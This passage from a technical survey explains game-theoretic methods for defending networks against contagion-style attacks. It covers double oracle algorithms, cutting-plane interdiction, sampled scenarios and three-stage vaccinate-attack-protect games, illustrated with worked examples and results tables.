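Tsai and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a game in which the defender has two strategies and the attacker has three. The numbers are the defender's payoffs, and the attacker's payoffs are their negatives.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
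| Defence 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The small game starts with defence 1 and attack C, which give the defender a payoff of 2. The attacker's oracle finds attack B, which lowers that payoff to −1. The defender's oracle returns defence 1 again because it is the best response to C. In the second round, the attacker therefore plays B with certainty. The attacker's oracle finds nothing better, but the defender's oracle finds defence 2, which earns 2 against B.

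In the third round, the small game has both defences and attacks B and C. If the defender plays defence 1 with probability p, it earns −p + 2(1 − p) against B and 2p − 2(1 − p) against C. These are equal at p = 4/7, so the defender plays defence 1 with probability 4/7 and defence 2 with probability 3/7, earning 2/7 against either attack. The same calculation gives the attacker probabilities of 4/7 for B and 3/7 for C. The algorithm then checks the full game again. Attack A would give the defender 15/7, so the attacker does not gain by switching to it, and neither defence earns more than 2/7 against the attacker's mix. The algorithm therefore stops, having solved the full game without adding attack A.

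Each round also gives lower and upper bounds on the game's value. After the first round, the defender knows that defence 1 guarantees at least −1 and that the attacker can hold the defender to at most 2 by playing C. After the third round, both bounds are 2/7. If both oracles are exact, a user who runs out of time can stop early and still know how far from optimal the current defence might be.

The algorithm always finishes, because each round adds at least one strategy from a finite set, but it can take a very long time. *CAP-DO* (2026), on solving families of related zero-sum games, cites a proof that double oracle takes exponentially long in some games. In the experiments of Tsai and colleagues, the small game usually stayed far smaller than the full one. Researchers have since used double oracle on power grids and on contagion games with hidden information.

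### What an approximate oracle guarantees

Finding the defender's exact best response is NP-hard, so a practical oracle has to approximate. Tsai and colleagues proved that the loss in quality carries over to the final defence in a simple way, but their theorem needs payoffs that are never negative. Let u be the expected number of nodes that the attacker does not win. Suppose the defender's oracle always finds a response worth at least α times the best one, while the attacker's oracle is exact. Let D and A be the two mixes when the algorithm stops, D* and A* the optimal mixes in the full game, and V the value u(D*, A*). Then:

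- u(D, A) is at least what the oracle's response earns against A, or the algorithm would have continued.
- The oracle's response earns at least α times the best response to A.
- The best response to A earns at least u(D*, A), since no mix can beat a best response.
- u(D*, A) is at least V, because D* secures V against every attack.

Together these give u(D, A) ≥ αV. Because the attacker's oracle is exact, A is the most harmful response to D, so D guarantees at least αV against any attacker.

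Tsai and colleagues define the defender's payoff as the negative of the number of nodes the attacker wins, but the theorem makes no sense for negative payoffs. If the best possible payoff is −100 and α is 0.63, the oracle would have to achieve −63, which is higher than the maximum. Defining the payoff as the number of nodes the attacker does not win avoids the problem. *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (Tang, 2018) uses non-negative payoffs. In that game, the defender places monitors, and the attacker chooses seeds and may alter the spreading probability on a few edges. The defender's payoff is the probability that the outbreak stays small or that a monitor catches it early.

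Even when it applies, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Suppose that on a network of 1,000 nodes the attacker could win 300 without opposition and 200 against the best defence. Guaranteeing that the defender keeps 63 per cent of the optimal 800 nodes limits the attacker only to 496, more than it could win unopposed. The greedy oracle gives a better limit because it prevents at least 63 per cent of the losses that the best response would prevent. The same four steps then limit the attacker to 37 per cent of 300 plus 63 per cent of 200, or about 237 nodes.

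If the attacker's oracle is also approximate, the algorithm has no guarantee, because it may stop before finding a more damaging attack.

### Four oracles

The exact oracle evaluates every set of picks. With 20 nodes and 3 picks, there are 1,140 sets. At 20,000 simulations per set, one call requires about 23 million simulations for each strategy in the opponent's mix.

The greedy oracle selects nodes by the same method as in influence maximisation. Budak and colleagues showed that the defender's choices have diminishing returns when both sides have the same probability on each edge, so greedy selection has the usual guarantee of at least 63 per cent of the optimum. The attacker's choices also have diminishing returns. This oracle still relies on simulation.

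The local-path oracle, which Tsai and colleagues call LSMI, keeps the greedy selection but replaces the simulations with a quick estimate. It follows only the shortest path from each pick to a node and ignores paths with a probability below 0.001. It considers the picks in order of distance, since a farther pick matters only if the nearer ones fail. Suppose a node is one edge from a defender's pick and two edges from an attacker's pick, with a probability of 0.3 on every edge. The attacker wins the node with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 6 per cent.

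The PageRank oracle scores nodes by their connections, using the method Brin and Page devised for ranking web pages. The attacker takes the highest-scoring nodes regardless of what the defender does. The defender takes the highest-scoring neighbours of the attacker's seeds.

Tsai and colleagues tested these oracles in different combinations on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many connections. Within 20 minutes, they could solve games of roughly these sizes:

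| Defender's oracle | Attacker's oracle | Nodes | Picks per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 15 | 3 |
| Greedy | Exact | 20 | 3 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 100 | 3 |
| Local-path | Exact | 20 | 3 |
| Local-path | Greedy | 100–200 | 3 |
| Local-path | Local-path | 450 | 20 |
| Local-path | PageRank | 700 | 20 |
| PageRank | Exact | 40 | 3 |
| PageRank | Greedy | 200–300 | 3 |
| PageRank | Local-path | over 1,000 | 20 |
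| PageRank | PageRank | over 1,000 | 20 |

A linear program for the full table could handle only 11 or 12 nodes. The guarantee covers only the first two rows, so it held only up to about 20 nodes, far fewer than the 300 to 500 leaders in a battalion's area.

### How well the defences worked

On scale-free networks of 80 to 240 nodes with 10 picks per side, every combination of the local-path and PageRank oracles gave the defender a payoff at least 30 to 40 per cent better than no defence. The attacker in these tests responded greedily, because an exact response took too long to compute. An optimal attacker could therefore leave the defender somewhat worse off, although a real attacker would face the same computing problem.

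PageRank worked well as the defender's oracle on the Afghan network but noticeably worse on scale-free networks. The Afghan network is made up of seven villages and a group of district leaders, and everyone within each cluster knows everyone else. In such a cluster, protecting a well-connected neighbour of the attacker's seed is nearly as good as protecting the seed. This is often not true in a sparse network, and the PageRank oracle never evaluates nodes beyond the seed's neighbours. Using PageRank as the attacker's oracle caused much smaller problems. Pairing it with a local-path oracle for the defender produced defences close to the best, and Tsai and colleagues concluded that this pairing offered the best balance of speed and quality.

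On the Afghan network, the local-path defender often picked the attacker's likely seeds, which gave it an even chance of winning each one at the start. The attackers all chose their seeds from the same four well-connected leaders. One of these leaders was far from the largest village, so the distance between seeds mattered as well as their connections.

When influence spreads poorly, the local-path defender randomises over many more nodes, because the attacker gets most of its support from the seeds themselves and the defender has to guess where they will be. The two pairs show this. When influence is certain to spread, tossing a coin between A and C is as good for the defender as choosing randomly among all four nodes, because picking either node in the attacker's pair limits the attacker to 1 node on average. If influence crosses an edge with probability 0.3, the attacker can exploit the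 coin toss by seeding B, which yields 1.15 nodes on average, while a random choice among all four nodes limits the attacker to about 1.06.

### Attackers who steer the whole spread

The attacker in this game chooses only the seeds, and chance determines how the contagion spreads from them, whereas a covert organisation recruiting through friends and relatives chooses each new target deliberately. Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi (2018) model this second kind of attacker in *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*. The defender first divides security resources among the nodes, and the attacker sees the allocation. The attacker then captures nodes one by one until time runs out. The time needed to capture the first node equals its number of neighbours plus the resources assigned to it. Each later node must have at least one captured neighbour, and its capture time is the same sum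 divided by its number of captured neighbours.

In an example from Waniek and colleagues, the first node has 3 neighbours and 1 unit of resources, so it takes 4 units of time to fall. The next three nodes take 8, 5 and 7 units. The last has 2 neighbours and 2 units of resources, but both neighbours have already fallen, so it takes (2 + 2)/2 = 2 units. The attack ends at time 26.

Finding the best order of attack is NP-complete even when the attacker knows the defence and the starting node, so the defender cannot easily predict the response to its plan. On a star, however, both sides can work out their best strategies. Suppose the star has a hub and four leaves, and the defender has 20 units of resources. If the defender puts 1.6 on the hub and 4.6 on each leaf, every node takes 5.6 units of time to capture, and an attacker with less time than that captures nothing. If the attacker has more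 time, the defender should put all 20 on the hub. The attacker can then capture one leaf in 1 unit of time but needs another 24 to capture the hub before it can reach the other leaves.

For general networks, Waniek and colleagues compared rules of thumb for allocating protection on random networks of 80 and 1,000 nodes and on four real social networks. Models in which an attack spreads by chance had suggested making all targets equally hard to capture. Against an attacker who chooses where to spread, this usually did considerably worse than dividing the resources evenly. It gave less protection to well-connected nodes because they already take longer to capture, even though capturing them opens up large parts of the network. Rules based on a node's position often did better. On the smaller networks, the most reliable ones scored a node by how many more nodes a group can reach when it joins,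 averaged over all possible groups. On networks of 1,000 nodes, protecting nodes in proportion to their number of neighbours worked best on random trees and networks with large hubs. No rule worked well on small-world networks, where shortcuts let the attacker reach weakly protected areas quickly. Computing an optimal attack was feasible only on the small networks, so Waniek and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 nodes only against a selection of attack rules.

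### Defenders who move resources during the attack

In *Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2020) let the defender move resources after an attack begins, as doctors and medical supplies can move between cities after an outbreak. The defender first allocates resources publicly, and the attacker then strikes one node. The attack reaches every node within a fixed number of steps, and the defender may then move a limited share of each node's resources to its neighbours. Any node that ends up with less than it needs is lost.

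Moving resources helps less than sharing them would. One unit at the hub of a star would protect the whole star if it could cover all the neighbours at once, as a camera might. But a doctor who goes to one neighbour leaves the hub and cannot also help the others, so a star of n nodes that each need one unit still needs n units.

Bai and colleagues calculated how much the defender needs to avoid any loss when an attack reaches two steps:

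| Network | Without moving resources | With moving resources |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 200 nodes | 1,037 | 587 |
| Facebook, 600 nodes | 600 | 524 |
| Twitter, 1,000 nodes | 1,000 | 623 |
| US air routes, 221 cities | 341 | 340 |

The air network probably gains so little because most of its routes can carry very little. Bai and colleagues limit the share a city can send along each route according to how busy that route is compared with the busiest one in the country.

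A computer can quickly decide whether the defender can save every node, because that question reduces to a linear program. When some losses are unavoidable, the defender must choose which nodes to give up, and this makes the problem NP-hard for both the initial allocation and the later moves. Bai and colleagues offer an approximation whose loss is at most twice the smallest loss possible with half the budget. In practice it did much better than this guarantee. On the Twitter network, with half the resources that the nodes need in total, it lost 55 nodes. The optimum was 53, and protecting the most valuable nodes first lost 302.

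### What the attacker can see

In the Afghan game, neither side sees the other's choice. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with a fixed defence that the attacker can see and a random one whose probabilities the attacker knows. Its model has no cascade; the defender places sensors on edges, and the attacker chooses routes to one or more targets.

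In the smallest example, two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack on a target gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while a detected one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. If the attacker sees where the sensor is, it uses only the other route, and the defender gets −1. If the defender instead picks the sensor's route at random with equal odds and hides the choice, each route is worth 1 to the attacker on average, so it attacks both targets. The sensor catches one of the two attacks, and the defender gets 0. The defender also gets 0 when both sides choose simultaneously.

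Lin and colleagues proved that a defender who announces the odds of its moves in advance never does worse than in simultaneous play, provided the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. As in any zero-sum game, announcing the odds and playing simultaneously are equally good for the defender when one side's payoffs are a fixed negative multiple of the other's, even if the attacker strikes several targets at once.

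Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's problem much harder. The safest route against a visible defence is a shortest path, which is quick to compute. Finding the best route against a hidden draw is NP-hard, because a single draw determines all the sensors together and no fixed risk per edge can represent that. In Lin and colleagues' tests on networks of up to eight nodes, the best route against the whole mix was also the best against some single sensor layout only 54 per cent of the time. The defender's best response is NP-hard too, so their version of the double-oracle method uses heuristics for both sides. On average, its payoff was within about 0.5 per cent of the exact solution, measured against the full range of payoffs, but one case was off by almost 16 per cent.

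### Learned best responses

Recent work replaces the oracles with machine learning. *CyGym* (2025) and *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) apply double oracle to computer networks where an action can involve any subset of the devices, which gives far too many actions to list. They approximate best responses with a neural network that learns to estimate how good an action is and a search that uses these estimates to build the subset one device at a time. But double oracle's exact convergence depends on the oracles returning true best responses. The algorithm in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) has the same difficulty in another setting. It stops when the value of the small game barely changes, which does not prove that no better strategy exists.

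Methods that solve only the defender's half of the contagion problem, with the attacker's seeds given, can now handle much larger networks. *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (2025) tests its method on a network of 400,727 nodes. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) reports that, on a network of 26,518 nodes and with a budget of 50, a learned method held a rumour to an average of 896 nodes, against 940 for a rival method. However, a defence tuned to known seeds can still do badly against an attacker who expects it.

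A well-informed attacker can also exploit the way a defender learns during the contest. In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who knows the defender's learning rule and can anticipate how the defence will change. This attacker significantly outperformed a defender who learned without accounting for such manipulation.

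## Protecting nodes before an attacker chooses where to start

In the counterinsurgency game, the defender hides its picks, but many defenders cannot. An intruder can probe a company's computers to find out which ones lack the latest security patches, and anyone can see which bridges have guards. These defenders face the basic interdiction problem, in which the attacker sees the protected set before choosing the seeds. Randomising doesn't help here, so the defender must find the best single set.

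*A cutting-plane algorithm for solving a weighted influence interdiction problem* (Hemmati, Smith and Thai, 2014) solves this problem exactly for a threshold model. *Mathematical Approaches to WMD Defense and Vulnerability Assessments of Dynamic Networks* (Smith, 2016), a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, explains the method step by step.

### The weighted influence interdiction problem

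Each node has a protection cost and a seeding cost, and each player has a budget. Protection is strong, meaning that it stops both seeding and transmission. After the attacker places its seeds, the spread runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step, a node falls if at least Q of its neighbours have already fallen. The attacker earns a weight for every node that falls. This weight can shrink over time, so a server that falls immediately can count for more than one that falls after its owner has copied the data elsewhere.

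The model can also handle nodes with different thresholds. The modeller adds Q dummy nodes that carry no weight, cost the attacker nothing to seed and cannot be protected. If Q is 3, the modeller can make a node fall after a single neighbour does by linking it to two dummies.

Under a threshold rule, the number of connections can be a poor guide to which nodes need protecting. Suppose that Q is 2, the attacker has two seeds and the defender can protect one node. The network has two separate parts, a hub with six leaves and a row of nine nodes in which each node is linked to the nearest two on either side. The hub has the most connections, but it can never bring down a leaf, because each leaf has only one neighbour. Protecting the hub doesn't help, because two adjacent seeds in the row still take all nine nodes there. If the defender instead protects the middle node of the row, the attacker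 can take at most five nodes. It can do this by seeding the third and sixth nodes, which together bring down the fourth, and then the second and first fall.

### Why the usual shortcut fails

Interdiction researchers often remove the inner problem with linear programming duality. Every maximising linear program has a dual, which is a minimising linear program with the same optimal value. In the 1955 railway study, for example, the largest flow equalled the capacity of the smallest cut. If the attacker's problem is a linear program, the modeller can replace it with its dual. The defender is also minimising, so a solver can then treat the whole game as one minimisation problem.

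Taking the dual of the attacker's problem requires choices that can vary continuously, but a node is either a seed or not. Suppose three nodes are all connected to each other, the attacker has one seed, and a node falls once two of its neighbours have fallen (Q = 2). Only the seeded node falls, because each of the others has one fallen neighbour. In a linear program, however, the attacker can put a third of a seed on each node. Each node then counts as two thirds fallen, with one third from its own seed and one third from its neighbours (half of their combined two thirds). The total is 2 nodes, and the dual has the same value. A defender who used the dual here would plan for an attack twice as damaging as any real one.

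A better linear program is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general, because the attacker's problem is NP-hard. Smith shows this for a simple case in which Q is 1, the spread lasts one step and all nodes count equally. An attacker with k seeds can then take the whole network only if every node is a seed or has a seed as a neighbour. Deciding whether such a set of k seeds exists is the dominating set problem, which is NP-hard. The defender's problem is therefore NP-hard as well.

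### The cutting-plane loop

Hemmati and colleagues' algorithm works with a list of attacks that grows as needed. Each attack on the list supplies a cut, an inequality that limits how low the damage can be under any protection. The loop runs as follows:

1. Find the protection with the least damage according to the cuts collected so far. The list is incomplete, so this figure is a lower bound on the damage that the best protection allows.
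2. Solve the attacker's problem exactly against that protection. The result is the damage the defender would really suffer, which is an upper bound.
3. If the lower bound equals the best upper bound so far, stop. Otherwise, turn the new attack into a cut and return to step 1.

A useful cut must equal the true damage for the current set of protected nodes and must not overstate the damage for any other set. Hemmati and colleagues obtain one by recording which fallen neighbours brought down each node. In an example from Smith with Q = 3 and equal weights, the attacker seeds nodes 1 to 4. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 then bring down node 5, while nodes 2, 3 and 4 bring down node 6. Finally, nodes 5 and 6 and one of the seeds bring down node 7.

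Suppose the defender now protects node 2 and the attacker repeats the same attack. Node 2 no longer falls, and nodes 5, 6 and 7 might not fall either, because the attack relied on node 2 to reach them. At least 7 − 4 = 3 nodes still fall. The same reasoning for every node gives the cut

damage ≥ 7 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 4x₃ − 3x₄ − 2x₅ − 2x₆ − x₇

where each x is 1 if the defender protects that node and 0 otherwise. The attacker may have a better reply than repeating the old attack, so the true damage can be higher but never lower.

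The cut becomes loose when the defender protects several nodes whose effects overlap. Protecting nodes 2 and 3 gives a bound of −1, although the seeds at nodes 1 and 4 would still fall, because the formula deducts nodes 5, 6 and 7 twice. The attacker can always seed the most valuable unprotected nodes, which sets a floor on the damage. As one remedy, the algorithm caps the deduction for each node at the difference between the current damage and this floor. Another version of the cut adds some of the double deductions back but needs extra variables.

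Choosing the recorded causes carefully can also help. If node 4 is also a neighbour of node 7, the algorithm can list it in place of node 6 as a cause of node 7's fall. Protecting node 6 then saves only node 6, so its coefficient drops from 2 to 1. The other coefficients stay the same, so the cut is tighter. In the tests that Smith summarises, linear cuts built from these records beat all the alternatives, including simpler cuts that deduct every node the protected node could have reached in time.

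The loop always ends because there are finitely many ways to protect the nodes, and the bounds meet as soon as one repeats. In the worst case, the loop may still have to try a huge number of them and solve an NP-hard attack problem for each.

Hemmati and colleagues therefore looked for faster ways to solve the attacker's problem. The simplest formulation has a yes-or-no variable for every node at every step, but the seeds determine the rest of the spread. A node with five neighbours and a threshold of 3, for example, stays safe as long as at least three of its neighbours have not fallen. With an inequality for each possible group of three neighbours, the solver can treat everything except the seeds as continuous and still get whole-number answers. The seeds must remain yes-or-no choices, because splitting the seed into thirds in the triangle would again give a total of 2.

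With these inequalities, the solver can choose the seeds in one problem and simulate the spread in another. Whether this split saves time depends on how many nodes the attacker may seed. Hemmati and colleagues tested three formulations, and the simplest was the fastest when 40 per cent of nodes could not be seeded. When 70 per cent could not be seeded, there were fewer seed sets to search, and the split method was faster.

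### Protection that only denies seeds

Tanınmış and Sinnl use the weaker kind of protection, which only prevents seeding. Write f(S) for the attacker's payoff from a set of seeds S. Denying a node takes some sets away from the attacker but leaves the payoff of every remaining set unchanged. If f is submodular and extra seeds never reduce it, any affordable set S supplies a simple cut:

damage ≥ f(S) − the sum of f({i}) over the denied nodes i in S

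To see why, let R be the part of S that the defender has not denied. The attacker can still seed R within budget, so the damage is at least f(R). Adding the denied seeds back to R would restore the damage to f(S). Because returns diminish, each denied seed i would add at most f({i}), the damage it causes on its own. So f(R) is at least f(S) minus the sum of f({i}) over the denied seeds.

Tanınmış and Sinnl illustrate the cut with a firm that wants to open shops at two of three sites while a rival tries to block it. In a cascade, the sites would be the possible seeds, and the shops' customers would be the nodes each seed can reach.

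| Site | Customers served | Value alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (5), c (6) | 11 |
| 2 | a (5), b (9) | 14 |
| 3 | a (5), c (6), d (4) | 15 |

Sites 1 and 2 together earn 20, because customer a counts only once. The basic cut from this pair is damage ≥ 20 − 11x₁ − 14x₂. If the rival blocks site 2, the cut gives a bound of 6, but site 1 alone earns 11. The bound is valid but 5 too low, because the cut subtracts customer a's value even though site 1 still serves that customer.

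An improved cut orders the seeds and subtracts, for each blocked seed, only the value it adds to the seeds before it. With site 2 first, site 1 adds only customer c, worth 6, so the cut is damage ≥ 20 − 14x₂ − 6x₁. If the rival blocks only site 1, the bound is now 14, exactly what site 2 earns.

Suppose the rival can block one site and starts with site 3. The firm's best reply is to open sites 1 and 2 for 20, which gives the improved cut above. Under this cut, blocking site 2 has the lowest bound, 6, so the rival tries it next. The firm would then open sites 1 and 3 and earn 15. Site 1 adds nothing to what site 3 earns alone, so the new cut is damage ≥ 15 − 15x₃. The bound is now 15 for blocking site 1 or site 2, and 20 for blocking site 3. Blocking site 2 achieves 15, so it is optimal. The loop proves this without computing the firm's reply to a block on site 1, which would have earned 24.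 The basic cuts would have required that calculation too.

These cuts can give wrong answers if the defender's protection also stops transmission, because such protection changes f. Suppose three nodes form a line, A–B–C, spread always succeeds, and the attacker has one seed. An attacker who seeds A takes all three nodes, and the cut from this attack deducts something only if the defender denies A. If the defender gives B strong protection, the cut still puts the damage at 3, although the attacker can now take only one node. A valid cut for strong protection must also deduct for protecting nodes that the attacker takes without seeding them. Hemmati and colleagues' cut deducts 2 for protecting B, giving the correct value of 1.

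Fixed thresholds can also invalidate the submodular cut, even when protection only denies seeds. Suppose three other nodes are influenced only by A and B, and each falls once both A and B have fallen. Seeding A and B together brings down all five nodes, but seeding either one alone brings down only that node. If the defender denies A as a seed, the cut gives a lower bound of 5 − 1 = 4 on the damage, but an attacker with two seeds can bring down only 2 nodes. The two methods therefore apply to different games.

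### How far the exact methods scale

Tanınmış and Sinnl tested their algorithm on 108 random games like the one with the shops. Each had 50 to 100 sites and as many customers. The attacker picked a tenth of the sites, and the defender could deny a tenth or a fifth. The best version of the algorithm solved all but 4 games within an hour, and in those 4 the bounds were at most 3 per cent apart. A leading general-purpose solver for bilevel problems solved none of the games, and its bounds were always at least 54 per cent apart.

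The stronger cuts account for much of this success. In one set of runs, the share of games solved within an hour rose from 56 per cent with basic cuts to 73 per cent with improved ones. It reached 93 per cent after Tanınmış and Sinnl added further refinements, including a rule that the defender never needs to deny a site while leaving open another that serves all the same customers and more.

The defender's budget also affects the running time. In games with 100 sites, each serving only nearby customers, and 10 picks for the attacker, the average time was 38 seconds with 10 denials and 42 minutes with 20. The 42-minute average includes runs that reached the time limit.

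In a second set of tests, which is closer to a contagion, the attacker selects items, and each item activates each target linked to it with a fixed probability, as in a one-step independent cascade. The algorithm solved games with 20 items in a few seconds at most. With 50 items, 500 targets and 20 picks for the attacker, it often ran out of time, and the bounds were still 3 to 12 per cent apart on average.

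These sizes are small compared with real networks, mainly because the attacker's problem is so hard. Related methods can handle much larger networks when the last player has an easy problem. Smith describes a game in which a defender reinforces some roads, an attacker damages some of the unreinforced ones, and the defender then takes the shortest remaining route. Finding a shortest route is quick, and an algorithm by Lozano and Smith solved this game on road networks with up to 300,000 nodes.

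### Random spread and sampled scenarios

Tanınmış and Sinnl's method covers influence maximisation in principle, but f is then an expected spread, which cannot be calculated exactly on a large network. Tanınmış Ersüs (2020) uses sampling instead in *Leader-Follower Games for Influence Spread in Social Networks*. In the misinformation spread minimisation problem, the defender protects some members of a social network, and the attacker then chooses who starts a false story. The story spreads under the linear threshold model with random thresholds.

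An equivalent way to generate the randomness is to select at most one incoming link for each node, each link with probability equal to its weight. The node falls if the node at the other end of the selected link falls. Each set of selections is a scenario, within which the spread is certain. In a scenario, at most one path leads from any seed to any node, so protecting a node on that path saves everything beyond it, as on the trees of the firefighter problem.

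There are too many scenarios to list. If 30 people each choose one of three incoming links or none, there are 4³⁰ scenarios, more than a billion billion. The modeller therefore draws a manageable number of scenarios at random and solves the attacker's problem for the average over that sample, a method called sample average approximation.

Sampling makes the attacker look stronger than it is. In the earlier example of the two pairs A–B and C–D, with one seed, no protection and a probability of 1/2 that the cascade crosses an edge, every seed has an expected spread of 1.5. If the modeller draws a single scenario, at least one of the two edges works three quarters of the time, and the attacker can then choose a seed in that pair and reach both nodes. The attacker's best expected spread therefore appears to be 1.75 on average. With two scenarios this average falls to about 1.69, and it approaches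 1.5 as the sample grows.

Tanınmış Ersüs sets out a three-stage procedure that estimates the size of this error. The description is for a companion problem, in which one side seeds first and the other then deactivates some of the seeds to reduce the spread, but the same steps work for an attacker who maximises:

1. Draw several small batches of scenarios and solve the problem exactly for each. The average of the optimal values is an optimistic bound, and each batch also supplies a candidate solution.
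2. Draw a larger sample, simulate the spread for every candidate and keep the best.
3. Estimate the value of this candidate on a still larger sample. The difference between this estimate and the optimistic bound shows how far from optimal the candidate might be.

Only the first stage requires hard optimisation, so its batches have to stay small. Better sampling can partly compensate for their size. Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each random threshold into as many equal intervals as there are scenarios and draws one value from each, so a small batch cannot consist mostly of low thresholds by chance.

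When the defender also uses a sample of scenarios to choose which nodes to protect, a second error arises in the opposite direction. The defender tends to pick a set that happens to do well in the sampled scenarios, so the protection looks better than it is. The two errors may partly cancel, which makes the sampled value of the game hard to interpret. A safer test is to fix the protection, draw new scenarios and solve the attacker's problem again.

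For larger networks, Tanınmış Ersüs uses search heuristics that do not guarantee an optimal set of nodes to protect. One is tabu search, which moves from one set to a similar one and avoids sets it has already tried. Another builds the protected set greedily. Each candidate set requires an estimate of the attacker's best reply, so Tanınmış Ersüs also replaces the sampling procedure with IMM, a fast influence maximisation method.

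The thesis also improves an exact algorithm that treats a listed attack as blocked if the defender protects any of its seeds. The algorithm looks for the protection that leaves the least harmful attacks unblocked. It works for any payoff, with or without diminishing returns, but it discards a whole attack when the defender protects a single seed, even though the other nine seeds of a ten-seed attack might do almost as much damage. A submodular cut deducts only the value of the protected seed, so where it applies, it can give a much better bound from the same attack.

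All of these methods assume that the modeller knows the probabilities from which to draw scenarios. Park and Bansal instead have the interdictor consider a set of probability distributions that might be correct. A cautious interdictor minimises the opponent's expected payoff under the distribution least favourable to the interdictor, while a bold one plans for the most favourable. In a cascade, the cautious approach would let the defender choose which nodes to protect without relying on a single estimate of how readily people pass a story on.

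They tested both kinds of attacker on medical data, where the attacker removes some of the measurements that a program uses to diagnose breast cancer. Against the cautious attacker, the program's accuracy ranged from 89 to 95 per cent over 100 noisy tests, about the same as when the attacker relied on known probabilities. Against the bold attacker, it ranged from 82 to 96 per cent. A defender who had prepared only for cautious attackers would therefore have underestimated how far accuracy could fall.

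## Vaccinate, attack, protect: the three-stage game and its computational cost

A defender can often act both before and after an attack. A company, for example, patches some of its computers in advance and disconnects others once a worm appears. Protect-then-seed games cover only the preparation, and the firefighter problem covers only the response. The multilevel critical node game, which Baggio, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Multilevel Approaches for the Critical Node Problem*, combines the two. It has three moves:

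1. The defender vaccinates up to a nodes.
2. The attacker sees the vaccinated nodes and infects up to k of the others.
3. The defender sees the infected nodes and protects up to c of the nodes that are still healthy.

The infection then takes every node it can reach without passing through a vaccinated or protected one. Vaccination and protection are both strong and differ only in timing. The defender places all the late protection at once, as in the firebreak problem, and not step by step as the infection spreads. If D is the vaccinated set, S the infected set and P the protected set, the game is:

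min over D with |D| ≤ a of [ max over S with |S| ≤ k of ( min over P with |P| ≤ c of loss(D, S, P) ) ]

The game is a trilevel problem in the family of defender-attacker-defender models, which Brown and colleagues introduced to study attacks on critical infrastructure. The attacker knows the whole network, so Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2022), in *Complexity of the multilevel critical node problem*, interpret the game as planning for the worst case. *Integer Programming Games* (2023) contrasts it with a version in which both sides choose at the same time, so the defender cannot respond to the attack.

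The last move can be written as an integer program. Let α be 1 for a node that survives and 0 for one that falls. For each node v, let z, y and x be 1 if the defender vaccinates it, the attacker infects it or the defender protects it. Two constraints reproduce the spread:

αᵥ ≤ 1 + zᵥ − yᵥ

αᵥ ≤ αᵤ + xᵥ + zᵥ, for every edge from u to v

The first constraint makes every infected node fall. The second makes an unvaccinated, unprotected node fall if one of its neighbours has fallen. The defender maximises the sum of the α values, so a node survives unless the constraints force it to fall.

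### Planning both defences together

Vaccinating or protecting a node affects the rest of the network in the same way as deleting it, which makes small games easy to solve by hand. Take a network in two separate parts. One is a row of eight nodes, each joined to the next, and the other is a hub with six leaves. Each player picks one node per move. The table shows the losses when the attacker does as much damage as possible in each part:

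| Vaccinated node | Row, no late protection | Hub and leaves, no late protection | Row, one late protection | Hub and leaves, one late protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth in the row | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Hub | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A defender who plans the vaccination without considering the later protection sees a worst-case loss of 7 nodes from vaccinating a node in the row and 8 from vaccinating the hub, and so chooses the row. The attacker then infects the hub. The defender can protect only one leaf, so 6 nodes are infected. A defender who plans both moves together vaccinates the hub. The attacker's best reply is to infect one of the two middle nodes of the row. The defender then cuts off the longer side, so 4 nodes are infected.

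The defender can still cut the row after the attack has begun, but must vaccinate the hub in advance, because the attacker would infect it first and late protection cannot save an infected node. With two late protections, the difference is larger. The defender who vaccinated the row loses 5 nodes, while the one who vaccinated the hub loses only 1, by blocking both sides of the infected node in the row. Adding leaves to the hub and nodes to the row can make this difference arbitrarily large.

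### The exact algorithm and what joint planning gains

Like the cutting-plane methods for protect-then-seed games, Baggio and colleagues' exact algorithm adds attacks to a list until a lower and an upper bound on the loss meet. The defender's program also includes a separate protection plan for each attack on the list, so the defender chooses a single vaccination plan but can respond differently to each attack.

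In the 15-node example, suppose the defender starts by vaccinating the fourth node in the row. The worst attack is then on the hub, and the defender loses 6 nodes. With only that attack on the list, vaccinating the hub appears to reduce the loss to 0. The worst attack against this choice is on the fourth node in the row, and the defender loses 4 nodes. With both attacks on the list, no vaccination keeps the loss below 4, so the bounds meet and vaccinating the hub is optimal.

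Finding the worst attack is the difficult step, because the value of an attack depends on the best protection against it. The algorithm applies linear programming duality to a version of the last move in which the defender can protect fractions of nodes. This version can greatly overstate how many nodes the defender can save. On a ring of eleven nodes with one infected, protecting one whole node saves only that node, but half a protection on each neighbour of the infected node would count as saving half of the other ten nodes, or five in total. An exact method must therefore also solve the protection problem with whole nodes.

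*Curriculum learning for multilevel budgeted combinatorial problems* (Nabli and Carvalho, 2020) reports the mean solution times of Baggio and colleagues' fastest version. It also reports results for a shortcut that chooses the vaccination as if there were no late protection, then solves the attack and the protection exactly. Ignoring late protection is the same mistake that the defender who vaccinated the row made, so the shortcut's shortfall measures the gain from joint planning.

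| Nodes | Joint planning, seconds | Separate planning, seconds | Average shortfall in nodes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 | 6 | 0.3% |
| 40 | 241 | 13 | 7.6% |
| 60 | 405 | 38 | 7.3% |
| 80 | 636 | 60 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 848 | 207 | 2.7% |

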